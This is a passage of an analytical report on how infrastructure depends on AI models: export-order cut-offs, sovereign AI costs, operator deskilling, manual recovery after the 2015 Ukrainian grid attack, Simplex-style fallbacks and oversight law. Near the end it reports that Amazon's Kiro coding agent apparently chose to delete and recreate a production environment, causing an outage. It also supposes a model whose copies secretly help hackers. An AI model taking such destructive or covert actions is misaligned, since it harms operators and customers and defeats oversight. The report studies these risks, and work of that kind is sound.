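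The order suggests that one of Farrell and Newman's conditions has changed since 2019. If export law can stop foreigners from using an American AI model, the government now has a legal tool to turn a technology company into a chokepoint. It is uncertain whether the law allows this, and Ghaffary and Eastland report that the order raised legal questions.

The cut-off was also clumsy, since American customers lost the models too. Future cut-offs may be more selective. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality, which would let them exclude foreigners and keep serving Americans. A cut-off would then harm the United States less, which would make the threat of one more believable.

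### What limits this power?

Competition between suppliers weakens a chokepoint. Farrell and Newman give the example of the oil market, which has too many sellers for any state to control. But competitors under the same government offer less protection. If the Spanish port had contracts with three American AI companies, it could cope with the bankruptcy of one, but a single government order could restrict all three. In the same month as the Anthropic order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI did so.

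Companies can also resist, but this seems more likely to delay or soften a cut-off than to prevent it. SWIFT kept its records from governments for about a decade but eventually handed over its data. OpenAI said that government approval of its customers shouldn't become the long-term default, and Anthropic is suing the Pentagon over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Both companies still did what the government wanted while they argued about it.

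In the long run, customers leaving may be the stronger limit on this power. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and they think America's allies could do the most damage by leaving because they have the best chance of building alternatives. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. The dispute over Iran led Germany's foreign minister to call for European payment channels, though Farrell and Newman doubted that the EU could build them. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) thinks the brief shutdown of Anthropic's models has made Europe more eager to have its own AI.

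Building an alternative can take many years, and a state that controls a chokepoint may get what it wants before then. The theory also doesn't cover how much harm a cut-off would do. A bank without payment messages has trouble almost immediately, but an electricity company can manage for a while without a forecasting model.

### Can countries afford their own AI?

Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, thinks Europe could soon depend on foreign AI for much more than office work. In a speech reported in Formosa Deportiva's *Europe must build own AI or risk getting cut off*, she predicted that within a few years AI would dispatch trains, check goods at the border and clear payments. A supplier that withdrew access or changed its terms would then affect every sector at once. She said this would give the supplier leverage that "no trade partner has ever held over Europe".

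According to Lagarde, the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe has 5%. American developers produced 59 notable models in the previous year and Chinese developers 35, while France and Britain produced one each. She doesn't think Europe has to match the best of these models. If it had models that were "good enough" for most tasks and ran them in its own data centres, a threat to cut it off would no longer be effective.

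Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, argues that relying on open models from elsewhere would leave Europe with second-rate technology, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. He also warns that the owner of a closed model can raise its price or retire a version without customers having a say. Retiring a version could be especially awkward for infrastructure operators, who might have to repeat months of safety tests before letting the new version control equipment. Mistral would benefit if Europe invested in its own AI companies, but these risks are real.

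Estimates of the cost vary widely. The EU's upper estimate for its sovereign AI bill is €18 billion, while research for CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, puts it at up to €115 billion over ten years. Those companies have an interest in a high figure because they don't want Europe to buy less from them. Even €115 billion would be only about €26 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people.

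Lagarde says AI could raise productivity by up to 4% over a decade. That would be worth around €700 billion a year to the EU by the end of that period, far more than either estimate. But Europe could get most of that gain by using American AI. Paying for its own AI makes sense mainly if it prevents costly cut-offs, or if businesses would otherwise be too worried about dependence to adopt AI. An analyst quoted by ITPro also warns that a shortage of skills can slow such projects.

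Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no country could become completely self-reliant in AI, because it requires minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people from all over the world. They count the United States as a leader in every layer except physical inputs such as minerals and energy, and the EU in every layer except computing hardware. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others, uses several suppliers and insists on common standards that make it easier to switch. The two think tanks behind the report receive donations from large American technology companies, which would prefer this approach to a policy of buying European, but the argument about supply chains doesn't depend on who funds them.

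Infosecurity Magazine's *Europe Doesn't Need to Decouple From US Tech* similarly argues that Europe mainly needs to know it could leave US tech. In April 2026, the European Commission deliberately divided cloud contracts worth up to €180 million among four European providers. Local servers help only if the user also controls the software that runs them. A port could keep its AI model on servers in Madrid and still be locked out if staff had to log in through an American company's identity service.

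For most infrastructure, being able to leave a provider should cost far less than building a rival to the best American models. Suppose the Spanish port could keep its open model ready for €2 million a year, and thinks there is a 5% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it €28 million. Its expected loss is €1.4 million a year, less than the price of the fallback, so it would probably decide against it. But if 50 ports made the same decision, a foreign government could use the threat of €1.4 billion in combined losses in a tariff dispute. Each port has little reason to consider that risk, but their government does, and it might sensibly pay for part of the fallbacks.

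## Are the skills and equipment for manual operation being lost?

Some of the skills and equipment for manual operation are being lost. Pilots who supervise automation seem to keep most of their hand-flying skills, but many struggle to keep track of where they are or to diagnose faults. On power grids, crews can still work most substation switches by hand, though a utility may not have enough trained people to reach them all quickly. When hackers cut power in parts of Ukraine in 2015, crews restored it by hand within about six hours, but the power companies then went without much of their automation for almost a year.

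### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the automatic system and takes over if it fails. Operators get less practice because they no longer do the routine work. When they do have to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

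Bainbridge's examples come from industrial plants. An experienced operator can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent years only watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy attempt to fix it.

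Even highly motivated people can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so plants need automatic alarms. Somebody then has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer uses more information and makes decisions faster than a person can, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

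Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that picture.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies rather than an experiment of her own. She worried, and the worry is still relevant, that later generations of operators wouldn't have the experience of those at the first automated plants, who had learned to run them by hand.

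A utility's staff can lose their manual skills or their understanding of the system, and the utility can also end up with too few staff. These losses don't necessarily happen together. A technician may remember how to close a circuit breaker but not know whether closing it is safe, and a utility may have ten people who know both when it needs fifty.

### What airline pilots forget

Airlines have used automation for decades, and researchers can safely test pilots in simulators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 Boeing 747 pilots to fly with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to move the controls) turned off.

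The pilots' manual flying skills held up fairly well. As they flew towards the airport without either aid, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases, compared with 2% on autopilot. There were so few pilots that this difference could be due to chance.

The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the route themselves. The researchers took away the flight computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, which all had once learned to do but none still practised. Nearly all tuned the beacons correctly, but seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot finished without a significant error.

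The researchers also secretly disabled the cockpit's fault warnings and made some instruments fail. When one altimeter went wrong, every pilot noticed something odd, yet 12 of the 16 still followed it away from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 set off the warning that the aircraft was close to stalling.

Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots might keep these skills by following closely what the computer does, but absent-minded pilots might make more errors anyway. The researchers also had no earlier test results for these pilots, so they couldn't measure how far each skill had declined.

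*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand skills. In that study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand on basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies may be compatible, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, while the later study used average deviations and so could detect pilots who were getting rusty but not yet making dangerous errors.

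Pilots don't always notice when their manual flying skills decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but on all five manoeuvres they fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, warns that continuous use of automation doesn't maintain manual flying skills, although it says automation has made flying safer overall.

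### Doctors who used AI

Autopilots are mostly conventional automation, so these studies don't show what happens to people who work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. The doctors were looking for adenomas, which can turn into cancer.

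The clinics then used the system on some days and turned it off on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and the three months after.

| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics introduced AI | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
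| Afterwards | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Differences in the patients' age and sex didn't explain the fall.

A heavier workload might explain the result. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers didn't know how long the doctors had spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

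The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Even with AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before. That difference could be chance, but a heavier workload or a change in the patients could also have lowered both later rates, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

Three months also seems too short for doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may have become less focused and motivated when working without the AI. An inattentive grid operator might recover within days of losing an AI assistant, whereas one who had forgotten how to plan safe maintenance would need retraining. The study is therefore a good reason to test people who work with AI, but weak evidence that AI has already made them less capable.

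### How Ukraine restored power by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, based on interviews with the companies' staff, reports that the attacks began within 30 minutes of each other. The American government blames hackers working for the Russian state.

The hackers had first emailed employees infected Microsoft Office documents, which installed malware if an employee allowed the built-in code to run. The hackers then collected passwords and used them to log in to the companies' control networks, apparently without having to pass a second check. They may have had access for six months or more before the attack, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

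At about 3:35 p.m., the hackers began to disconnect 30 substations at one of the companies by opening circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines. They attacked more than 50 substations across all three companies, using the companies' own control software, which worked as designed. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how employees could only watch as the hackers shut substations down.

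The hackers then made it harder to restore the power. They wiped some of the companies' computers so that they wouldn't start. They also destroyed the software in small converters that pass commands from the control room to the substations, so even a working control room couldn't have closed the breakers there. They scheduled the backup power supplies for some servers to switch off. At one company, they flooded the call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report outages.

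After the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, crews travelled to the substations, switched them to manual and closed the breakers on site. Service returned within three to six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. In *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway give much of the credit to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually. The operators had learned this from ordinary problems such as lightning strikes and broken equipment. Lee and Conway both investigated the attack, though Lee also runs a company that sells security for industrial systems.

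The companies took far longer to return to normal operation. They were still working under constraints when American investigators reported in February 2016, and Lee and Conway say they went without automation for almost a year. Without remote control, a company has to keep people at its substations or send them out whenever it needs to operate a switch. It may also not know about a fault until a customer calls.

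The attack was small for a national grid. SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on the power system as low, since it affected only a small proportion of Ukraine's customers for a few hours. A larger attack would have needed more crews, as a simple estimate shows:

restoration time = substations × hours per substation / crews

If a crew needs 45 minutes per substation, including the drive, ten crews would finish 50 substations in just under four hours, while three would need 12.5 hours. If the hackers had disconnected 500 substations, ten crews working without a break would have needed more than a day and a half.

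### Could a more automated grid do the same?

Ukraine's equipment helped its crews. Its substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a 2016 EnergyWire article. But the three companies had enough automation for hackers to open breakers remotely, which SANS and E-ISAC think made them attractive targets.

Newer substations may be harder to recover. Most large breakers still have controls on site, because technicians need them for maintenance. But a breaker also relies on a protective relay, a device that detects a short circuit and signals the breaker to open. Many relays are now small computers. If hackers corrupted one, a crew might be able to close the breaker, but the line would be unprotected.

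A person can close a switch by hand, but nobody can manually control the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, because they have to adjust their current thousands of times a second. If the inverters' software is gone, someone has to reinstall it before the solar farm can supply any power. On a grid with a lot of solar power and batteries, manual operation could therefore reconnect the lines without restoring much of the generation.

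Attackers have also automated their work. Lee and Conway say that the 2015 attack took 20 people about 45 minutes. A year later, the same hackers had malware called CRASHOVERRIDE that could do similar work in 45 seconds, and utilities can't cut their crews' driving time to match.

Other industries have also managed without their usual controls. In 2023, hackers disabled a controller at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff ran the station by hand. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, retired workers came back to help because they remembered the older paper methods. In another ten years fewer people will remember those methods, which fits Bainbridge's worry about later generations.

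Incidents like these can show that a crew coped, but not whether it would have coped better ten years earlier. Storms also give line crews in many countries regular practice at repairing the grid under pressure. Engineers have good reasons to doubt that a more automated grid could recover as quickly as Ukraine's did, but no highly automated grid has yet faced an attack of that kind.

### Telephones, clocks and analogue controls

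Manual operation depends on communication, because a crew needs to know that nobody is working on a line before closing the breaker. Old copper telephone lines carry electricity from the exchange, which has its own batteries, so a simple phone keeps working when a house loses power. A fibre line carries no power, so the equipment at the customer's end stops in a power cut unless it has a battery.

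Britain is due to close its copper telephone network in January 2027. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, expects phone companies to offer customers who rely on a landline a way to reach the emergency services for at least an hour in a power cut, but the Iberian blackout lasted up to 16 hours in Spain. Large grid operators often have their own telephone and radio networks, so the loss of copper may matter more for small utilities and for calling in staff from home.

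Mobile phones are the obvious substitute, but masts have limited batteries and many rely on satellites for accurate time. Some 4G and 5G networks need their masts' clocks to stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common reference, or neighbouring masts may interfere with one another. If a mast loses its satellite signal, its own clock slowly drifts:

time before trouble = allowed error / rate of drift

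A good quartz clock might drift by one part in 10 billion, which would use up the 1.5 microseconds in 15,000 seconds, or about four hours. A small atomic clock that drifts a tenth as fast would take about 42 hours. Some networks can also receive the time over a cable.

Grid operators also use satellite time to compare measurements from distant substations. Without it, they would have a less detailed view of the grid, but generator governors would still work. Ground-based radio signals could serve as a backup. The United States turned off its Loran radio navigation network in 2010, while Britain announced funding in 2025 to develop a modern version.

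American lawmakers have also considered going back to simpler controls. In 2019, partly because of what happened in Ukraine, Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. It set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories and energy companies would look for ways to isolate the most important equipment from hackers, including analogue devices and controls that a person has to operate physically. For example, a mechanical device that shuts off the steam when a turbine spins too fast has no software for a hacker to change. The law authorised $10 million for the pilot but didn't require any utility to install such devices.

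Analogue controls need maintenance, spare parts for them may become scarce, and those that need a person on site are slow. They make the most sense for a few functions whose failure could cause serious damage, such as stopping a turbine, and much less sense for balancing a whole grid.

### Practice and what it costs

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Where that isn't practical, they can use a simulator. A basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic and more expensive one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general ways of solving problems. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice at work.

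Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports on 22 airlines, and all the European ones that responded said their pilots practised manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. But practice also has to include surprises. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers think airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

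Grid operators hold drills too. Every two years, NERC runs GridEx, in which utilities respond to simulated attacks. In 2018, the American defence research agency DARPA held a more realistic exercise on Plum Island, near New York, where engineers tried to restart a small isolated grid while a team of mock attackers interfered. NRECA (2018) describes a workshop for American electricity cooperatives that covered disconnecting all nonessential computers and network links, rebuilding control systems from scratch and borrowing specialists from other utilities.

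Official advice has become more explicit about working without computers. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA told operators to plan for a control system that was actively working against them, and to practise running or shutting down equipment safely in that situation. In May 2025, CISA and three other American agencies advised operators of industrial equipment to practise manual control and to test regularly whether they could run the equipment while it was disconnected from other networks. In October 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to keep emergency plans on paper or offline, and to decide how staff would communicate without work email.

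Written plans for manual operation cost little, and most of the cost of practice is staff time. Suppose a utility has 140 operators and field staff, and each spends two extra days a year on drills. At $600 a day per person, the drills would cost $168,000 a year, excluding the cost of a simulator. Suppose also that the practice would cut a 12-hour outage for 200,000 customers to six hours, and that each hour without power costs a customer $5. The drills would save $6 million in one such outage, enough to cover their cost if such an outage happened once every 35 years.

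Keeping more staff costs much more than training existing staff. Expanding the utility with three crews to ten would cost about $2.1 million a year, assuming three people per crew and $100,000 per person. An outage like the one above would have to happen about every three years to justify that expense. Utilities can spread the cost by sharing crews, as they already do after storms, but sharing wouldn't help if an attack hit them all on the same day.

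## Could conventional software and human operators replace AI controllers?

Conventional software and people could replace most of the AI that infrastructure operators use today, though the result would often be slower or more expensive. Replacement is hardest for tasks that require a response within about a second and that no ordinary program can do, such as driving a lorry through traffic.

| If the AI stopped | Examples | What usually takes longest |
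|---|---|---|
| A simpler program could do the job slightly worse | Forecasting demand, routing warehouse robots, deciding when a battery sells | Bringing the older program up to date and testing it |
| People could do the job at lower volume | Checking outage requests, booking lorries | Finding and training staff |
| Nothing else could do the job in time | Driving in traffic, steering a weeder's blades around crops | Changing or replacing the equipment |

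A simpler program can take over some newer uses of AI. In December 2025, the British grid company National Grid tested software from Emerald AI that slows less urgent computing in data centres when the grid is under strain, according to the trade publication Verdict. If the software failed, a data centre could still reduce demand by pausing jobs in a fixed order, though this would be cruder.

Even when nothing can replace the AI, the work may still get done another way. A weeder moving at 1.5 metres a second through crop plants 25 cm apart passes six plants a second in each row. Nobody could steer its blades by hand at that speed, but workers with hoes could weed the field over several days. On power grids, fixed rules already handle nearly everything that has to happen within a second, so few grid tasks belong in the last row of the table.

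### What takes the time

Suppose a port loses the learned model that assigns containers to stacks and goes back to an older rule-based program. Loading current records into that program takes two days, and testing it takes another ten. Staff need five days of training, which they can do during the tests, so the switch takes 12 days and faster training wouldn't shorten it. If the port had kept the older program running on live data and tested it every month, it might be able to switch within an hour.

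When people take over from AI, what matters most is how many extra staff they need. California's grid operator would need about five full-time analysts to do the 40 hours of daily reviewing that its AI tool, Genie, now does overnight. The freight broker described earlier, whose 100 staff arrange 2,500 loads a day with AI agents, would need another 150 people to arrange the same number by phone. It could hardly hire and train that many in a week, especially if its competitors had lost the same agents and were hiring too.

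Changing equipment can take far longer. The port of Auckland needed about three years to fit driver's cabs to its 27 automated carriers.

### Hydro-Québec's old and new forecasts

Hydro-Québec, the public utility that supplies most of Quebec's electricity, has kept its older forecasting programs running beside its AI. Many homes in the province use electric heating, so demand depends heavily on the weather. A one-degree change in Montreal's temperature can shift demand by 100 MW, according to a summary by the open-source software group LF Energy (2024) of a talk by Stéphane Dellacherie, a researcher at the utility.

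The utility began forecasting with AI in 2018, using a simple neural network to predict demand at one substation. This did so much better than the existing method that the company started a research project, and in October 2023 it put into service the deep neural networks that now produce its main forecast. According to Verdict, the older models use several dozen mathematical functions with hundreds of parameters, which an algorithm fits to past demand. So they also learn from data in a limited sense, but engineers choose the functions and adjust the parameters themselves. When the old and new forecasts differ widely, staff can investigate.

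On 22 May 2024, during a heatwave, the oldest model, which was the fallback, predicted that demand would fall as it usually did. Demand did not fall, and an operator had to correct the forecast by 1,500 MW. The neural networks had correctly predicted that demand would stay up.

Verdict attributes this account to the utility's own assessments of its AI in 2024. The *Annual Review 2024* from Hydro-Québec's research centre has a short paragraph on forecasting. The paragraph says the centre's teams use AI to improve forecasts for energy traders and system planners, but it doesn't mention the heatwave. A single day that the utility picked to illustrate a success is also weak evidence of how the models compare over a year.

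Sylvain Clermont, lead author on a United Nations case study of the project, told Verdict that both kinds of model are quite accurate on a typical day. The older ones do badly on unusual days, which he says are becoming more frequent. But learned models can also do badly in unusual conditions. Dang's *The Evolution of Grid Operations* describes a French prototype that suggests three possible actions to a grid operator, who can accept, change or reject them. Its models worked well until a heatwave in the summer of 2024 changed how people used electricity. Keeping both kinds of forecast therefore seems sensible, since either may fail.

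Hydro-Québec could probably avoid a blackout if it suddenly lost its neural networks, but its forecasters would have much more work. Dellacherie said the new models had reduced human intervention in forecasting by 95%. If the old workload returned, staff would have to intervene about 20 times as often, and they may be out of practice.

Clermont expects the utility to stop using the old models once it is confident in the new ones. That would save maintenance work but make the utility more dependent on AI. If it later needed the old models again, engineers would have to refit hundreds of parameters to current demand and test the results. A model tested in spring might still be wrong in January, when heating demand is highest.

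### What a worse forecast costs

Grid operators keep spare capacity, called reserve, in case demand is higher than forecast or supply is lower. If the errors follow a bell curve, this much reserve would be enough 99% of the time:

reserve = 2.33 × √(demand error² + supply error²)

Each error here is a standard deviation, which measures the typical size of a miss. The errors are squared before being added because high demand and low supply don't usually coincide.

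Suppose a utility that forecasts demand with AI has a demand error of 300 MW and a supply error of 400 MW, for a combined error of 500 MW. It needs reserve equal to 2.33 times the combined error, or 1,165 MW. Without the AI, the demand error rises to 400 MW and the utility needs about 1,318 MW. A demand forecast that is a third worse thus requires only 13% more reserve. If each megawatt of reserve costs $10 an hour, the extra 153 MW costs $1,530 an hour, or about $13.4 million a year.

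A large utility could afford that, but some days are much worse than the average. A forecast error of 1,500 MW, like the one in May 2024, would exceed the whole reserve in this example. Operators could start more plants or buy power from a neighbour if they noticed the error in time, but they might have to cut off customers if they trusted the forecast. Mitacs, a Canadian research organisation, notes in its description of a Hydro-Québec project that a utility can also lose sales through forecast errors, because it may hold back power it could have sold to neighbouring markets.

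### A simple controller that can take over

Forecasters usually have hours to switch from one model to another. If an AI controller is moving a machine, a backup may have to take over in a fraction of a second, before anyone can tell whether the AI has made a mistake.

The Simplex architecture is a way to do this. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could try new control software on running equipment. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully check, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them.

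Engineers first work out a safe region, which is the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always keep the equipment within its limits. The complex controller can operate freely inside that region. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the equipment could leave the region before the next check. If it could, the monitor switches control to the simple controller. The system's safety doesn't depend on the learned model, so engineers don't need to understand it.

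Suppose an AI controller drives a carrier around a container yard, and the simple controller can only brake. The carrier needs this much clear space ahead:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 6 metres a second, the carrier travels 3 metres during a half-second delay and another 9 metres while braking at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 12 metres to stop. The AI can choose any route as long as the carrier stays more than 12 metres from an obstacle. When the gap shrinks to 12 metres, the monitor applies the brakes and the carrier stops just in time.

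The main weakness is that engineers have to know where the safe region ends. If rain halves the braking, the carrier needs 21 metres to stop. A monitor still set to 12 metres will brake too late, and the carrier will hit the obstacle at about 4.2 metres a second, even though the monitor and the simple controller both worked as designed. Engineers could always allow for the worst weather, but then the carrier would keep stopping unnecessarily on dry days.

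The monitor also needs the obstacle's location. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a wall without AI, but on a public road, telling a plastic bag from a child may require a learned model, in which case the monitor itself depends on AI.

The safe region is much harder to work out for a whole power grid than for one carrier, because thousands of devices on the grid affect one another. Shortly before Spain's 2025 blackout, the voltage was still within its operating range, so a monitor that checked only that range would have detected no problem.

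Simplex works best when the simple controller has something safe to do. In a chicken barn, a thermostat can override a faulty AI controller and run the fans. In a driverless lorry, the simple controller can brake to prevent a crash, but the lorry may then block a road, as Waymo's taxis did in San Francisco, and someone still has to deliver the freight.

### Keeping a weaker model ready

Simple devices such as thermostats and brakes can't replace every AI system. A language model that reads shipping documents and books lorries, for example, may have no simple program that does the same job. Under a "safe fallback" proposal, regulators would require AI providers to keep a weaker, more trusted model ready for customers who rely on such systems. If a provider had to shut down its main model because it was dangerous, it would send customers' requests to the weaker one until it had fixed the problem.

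Suppose a provider finds signs that copies of its newest model are secretly helping hackers, while thousands of companies use that model to defend their networks. The provider would notify those companies, redirect their requests to last year's model and adjust the instructions to suit the older model. The companies would put human security experts on call. The provider and the companies would already have rehearsed these steps.

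The argument for a legal requirement is that a provider bears only part of the harm if a dangerous model stays on, but loses revenue if it switches the model off. A provider would also find it easier to shut down a model on weak evidence if its customers could keep working without it.

Falling back on an older, weaker model could leave people with much more work, even if that model seemed nearly as good. If a freight company gets 2,000 requests a day and its main model handles 95% of them without help, staff deal with the other 100. They would have to deal with 400 if the older model handled 80%. The provider would also need enough computers to run the older model for all its customers at once, although it could reuse the ones that had been running the main model.

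An older AI model isn't necessarily a safer backup. Companies often train successive models on similar data with similar methods, so both may have the same hidden fault. A cyberattack on the provider or a power cut at its data centre may also stop both models at once. For infrastructure, it would be safer to have a fallback on the operator's own computers and to use ordinary software wherever it can do the job.

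### When customers lost Claude

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the American export order, its customers could still use older Claude models such as Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that used Fable and consider redirecting it. Companies could easily miss some, because software that automatically chooses the newest model may have switched to Fable.

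Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* reports on a few of the customers. Suvrankar Datta, who leads a research group on AI in healthcare, had planned to test Fable on medical questions. He said that "everything stopped" and that his team was going back to Opus 4.8 completely. The withdrawal disrupted his research plan but not patient care. Aryan Grover, who runs a legal technology company, was more worried that American competitors would get Fable back first.

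Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) includes no apology for particular losses and no figures for them, and nobody else seems to have measured them. The suspension is therefore good evidence only that some customers could quickly go back to an older model when the new one had been on sale for three days.

Since Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic has used a small version of this fallback every day. If a safety filter blocks a request to Fable, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter also catches more harmless requests during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that Fable had become worse. Customers may therefore notice even an automatic switch to a slightly weaker model.

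In February 2026, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a model without safeguards against use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says that the department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products. They could not fall back on an older Claude model, because the label applied to the whole company.

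Officials don't appear to have published how many offices used Claude, what they replaced it with, how long that took or whether the work suffered, and classification may keep that information secret. Those details could have made the switch the best available test of whether a large institution can replace an AI system it already relies on.

### AI tools and Amazon's outages

Operators who want to go back to conventional software need people who can write and repair it. Software companies now give much of that work to AI tools. Amazon's experience suggests how this can go wrong, although Amazon disputes that account.

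Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that one of its systems was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder. Several employees also described a second incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee said the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the AI agent work without intervention.

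Amazon answered that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that an engineer's access controls were set up wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It described the December event as extremely limited, saying that it affected only a cost-tracking service for customers in one of 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

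The two accounts of the December incident are partly compatible, since Kiro chose to delete the system and the wrong permissions allowed it to. An ordinary program with the same permissions would have deleted the system only if somebody had told it to. Amazon has since required a second person to review such access, which is sensible whichever account is right.

A much larger AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Replacing AI with conventional automation therefore wouldn't have prevented it.

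Amazon had a similar dispute over its shopping site in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that internal documents had listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said only one of them involved AI tools, and that AI wasn't the cause.

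An Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues relied on AI so much that they had essentially stopped reviewing code. That is one anonymous opinion, but the habit it describes could weaken fallbacks. If a coding tool disappears, the programs it wrote will keep running, but the staff may not understand them well enough to fix one that breaks. A utility could also ask an AI tool to write the simple controller meant to take over from its AI. Unless engineers checked that code themselves, the utility would have no good reason to trust its backup.

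## What manual override and human oversight does the law require, and can it work?

The main rules on AI in infrastructure don't require operators to prove that they could keep a service running without AI. The European Union's AI Act will require that people can oversee and stop some AI systems in infrastructure, but only from December 2027. Montana requires only a written policy, and New York has ordered its utilities to list their AI uses. The strongest text on manual fallbacks, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is voluntary.

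| Rule | Status | From when | Must people be able to stop the AI? | Must the service be able to run without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | December 2027 for infrastructure | Yes, if the system is high-risk | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding, but fines are on hold | January 2026 | It requires human supervision in general terms | Not expressly |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Binding | April 2025 | No | No |
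| New York's order to utilities | Binding | First reports due in November 2026 | No | No |
| Principles from CISA and its partners | Advice | December 2025 | Yes | Yes |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the Act's introductory notes, such components protect infrastructure or people, but the infrastructure can function without them. The notes' examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in data centres.

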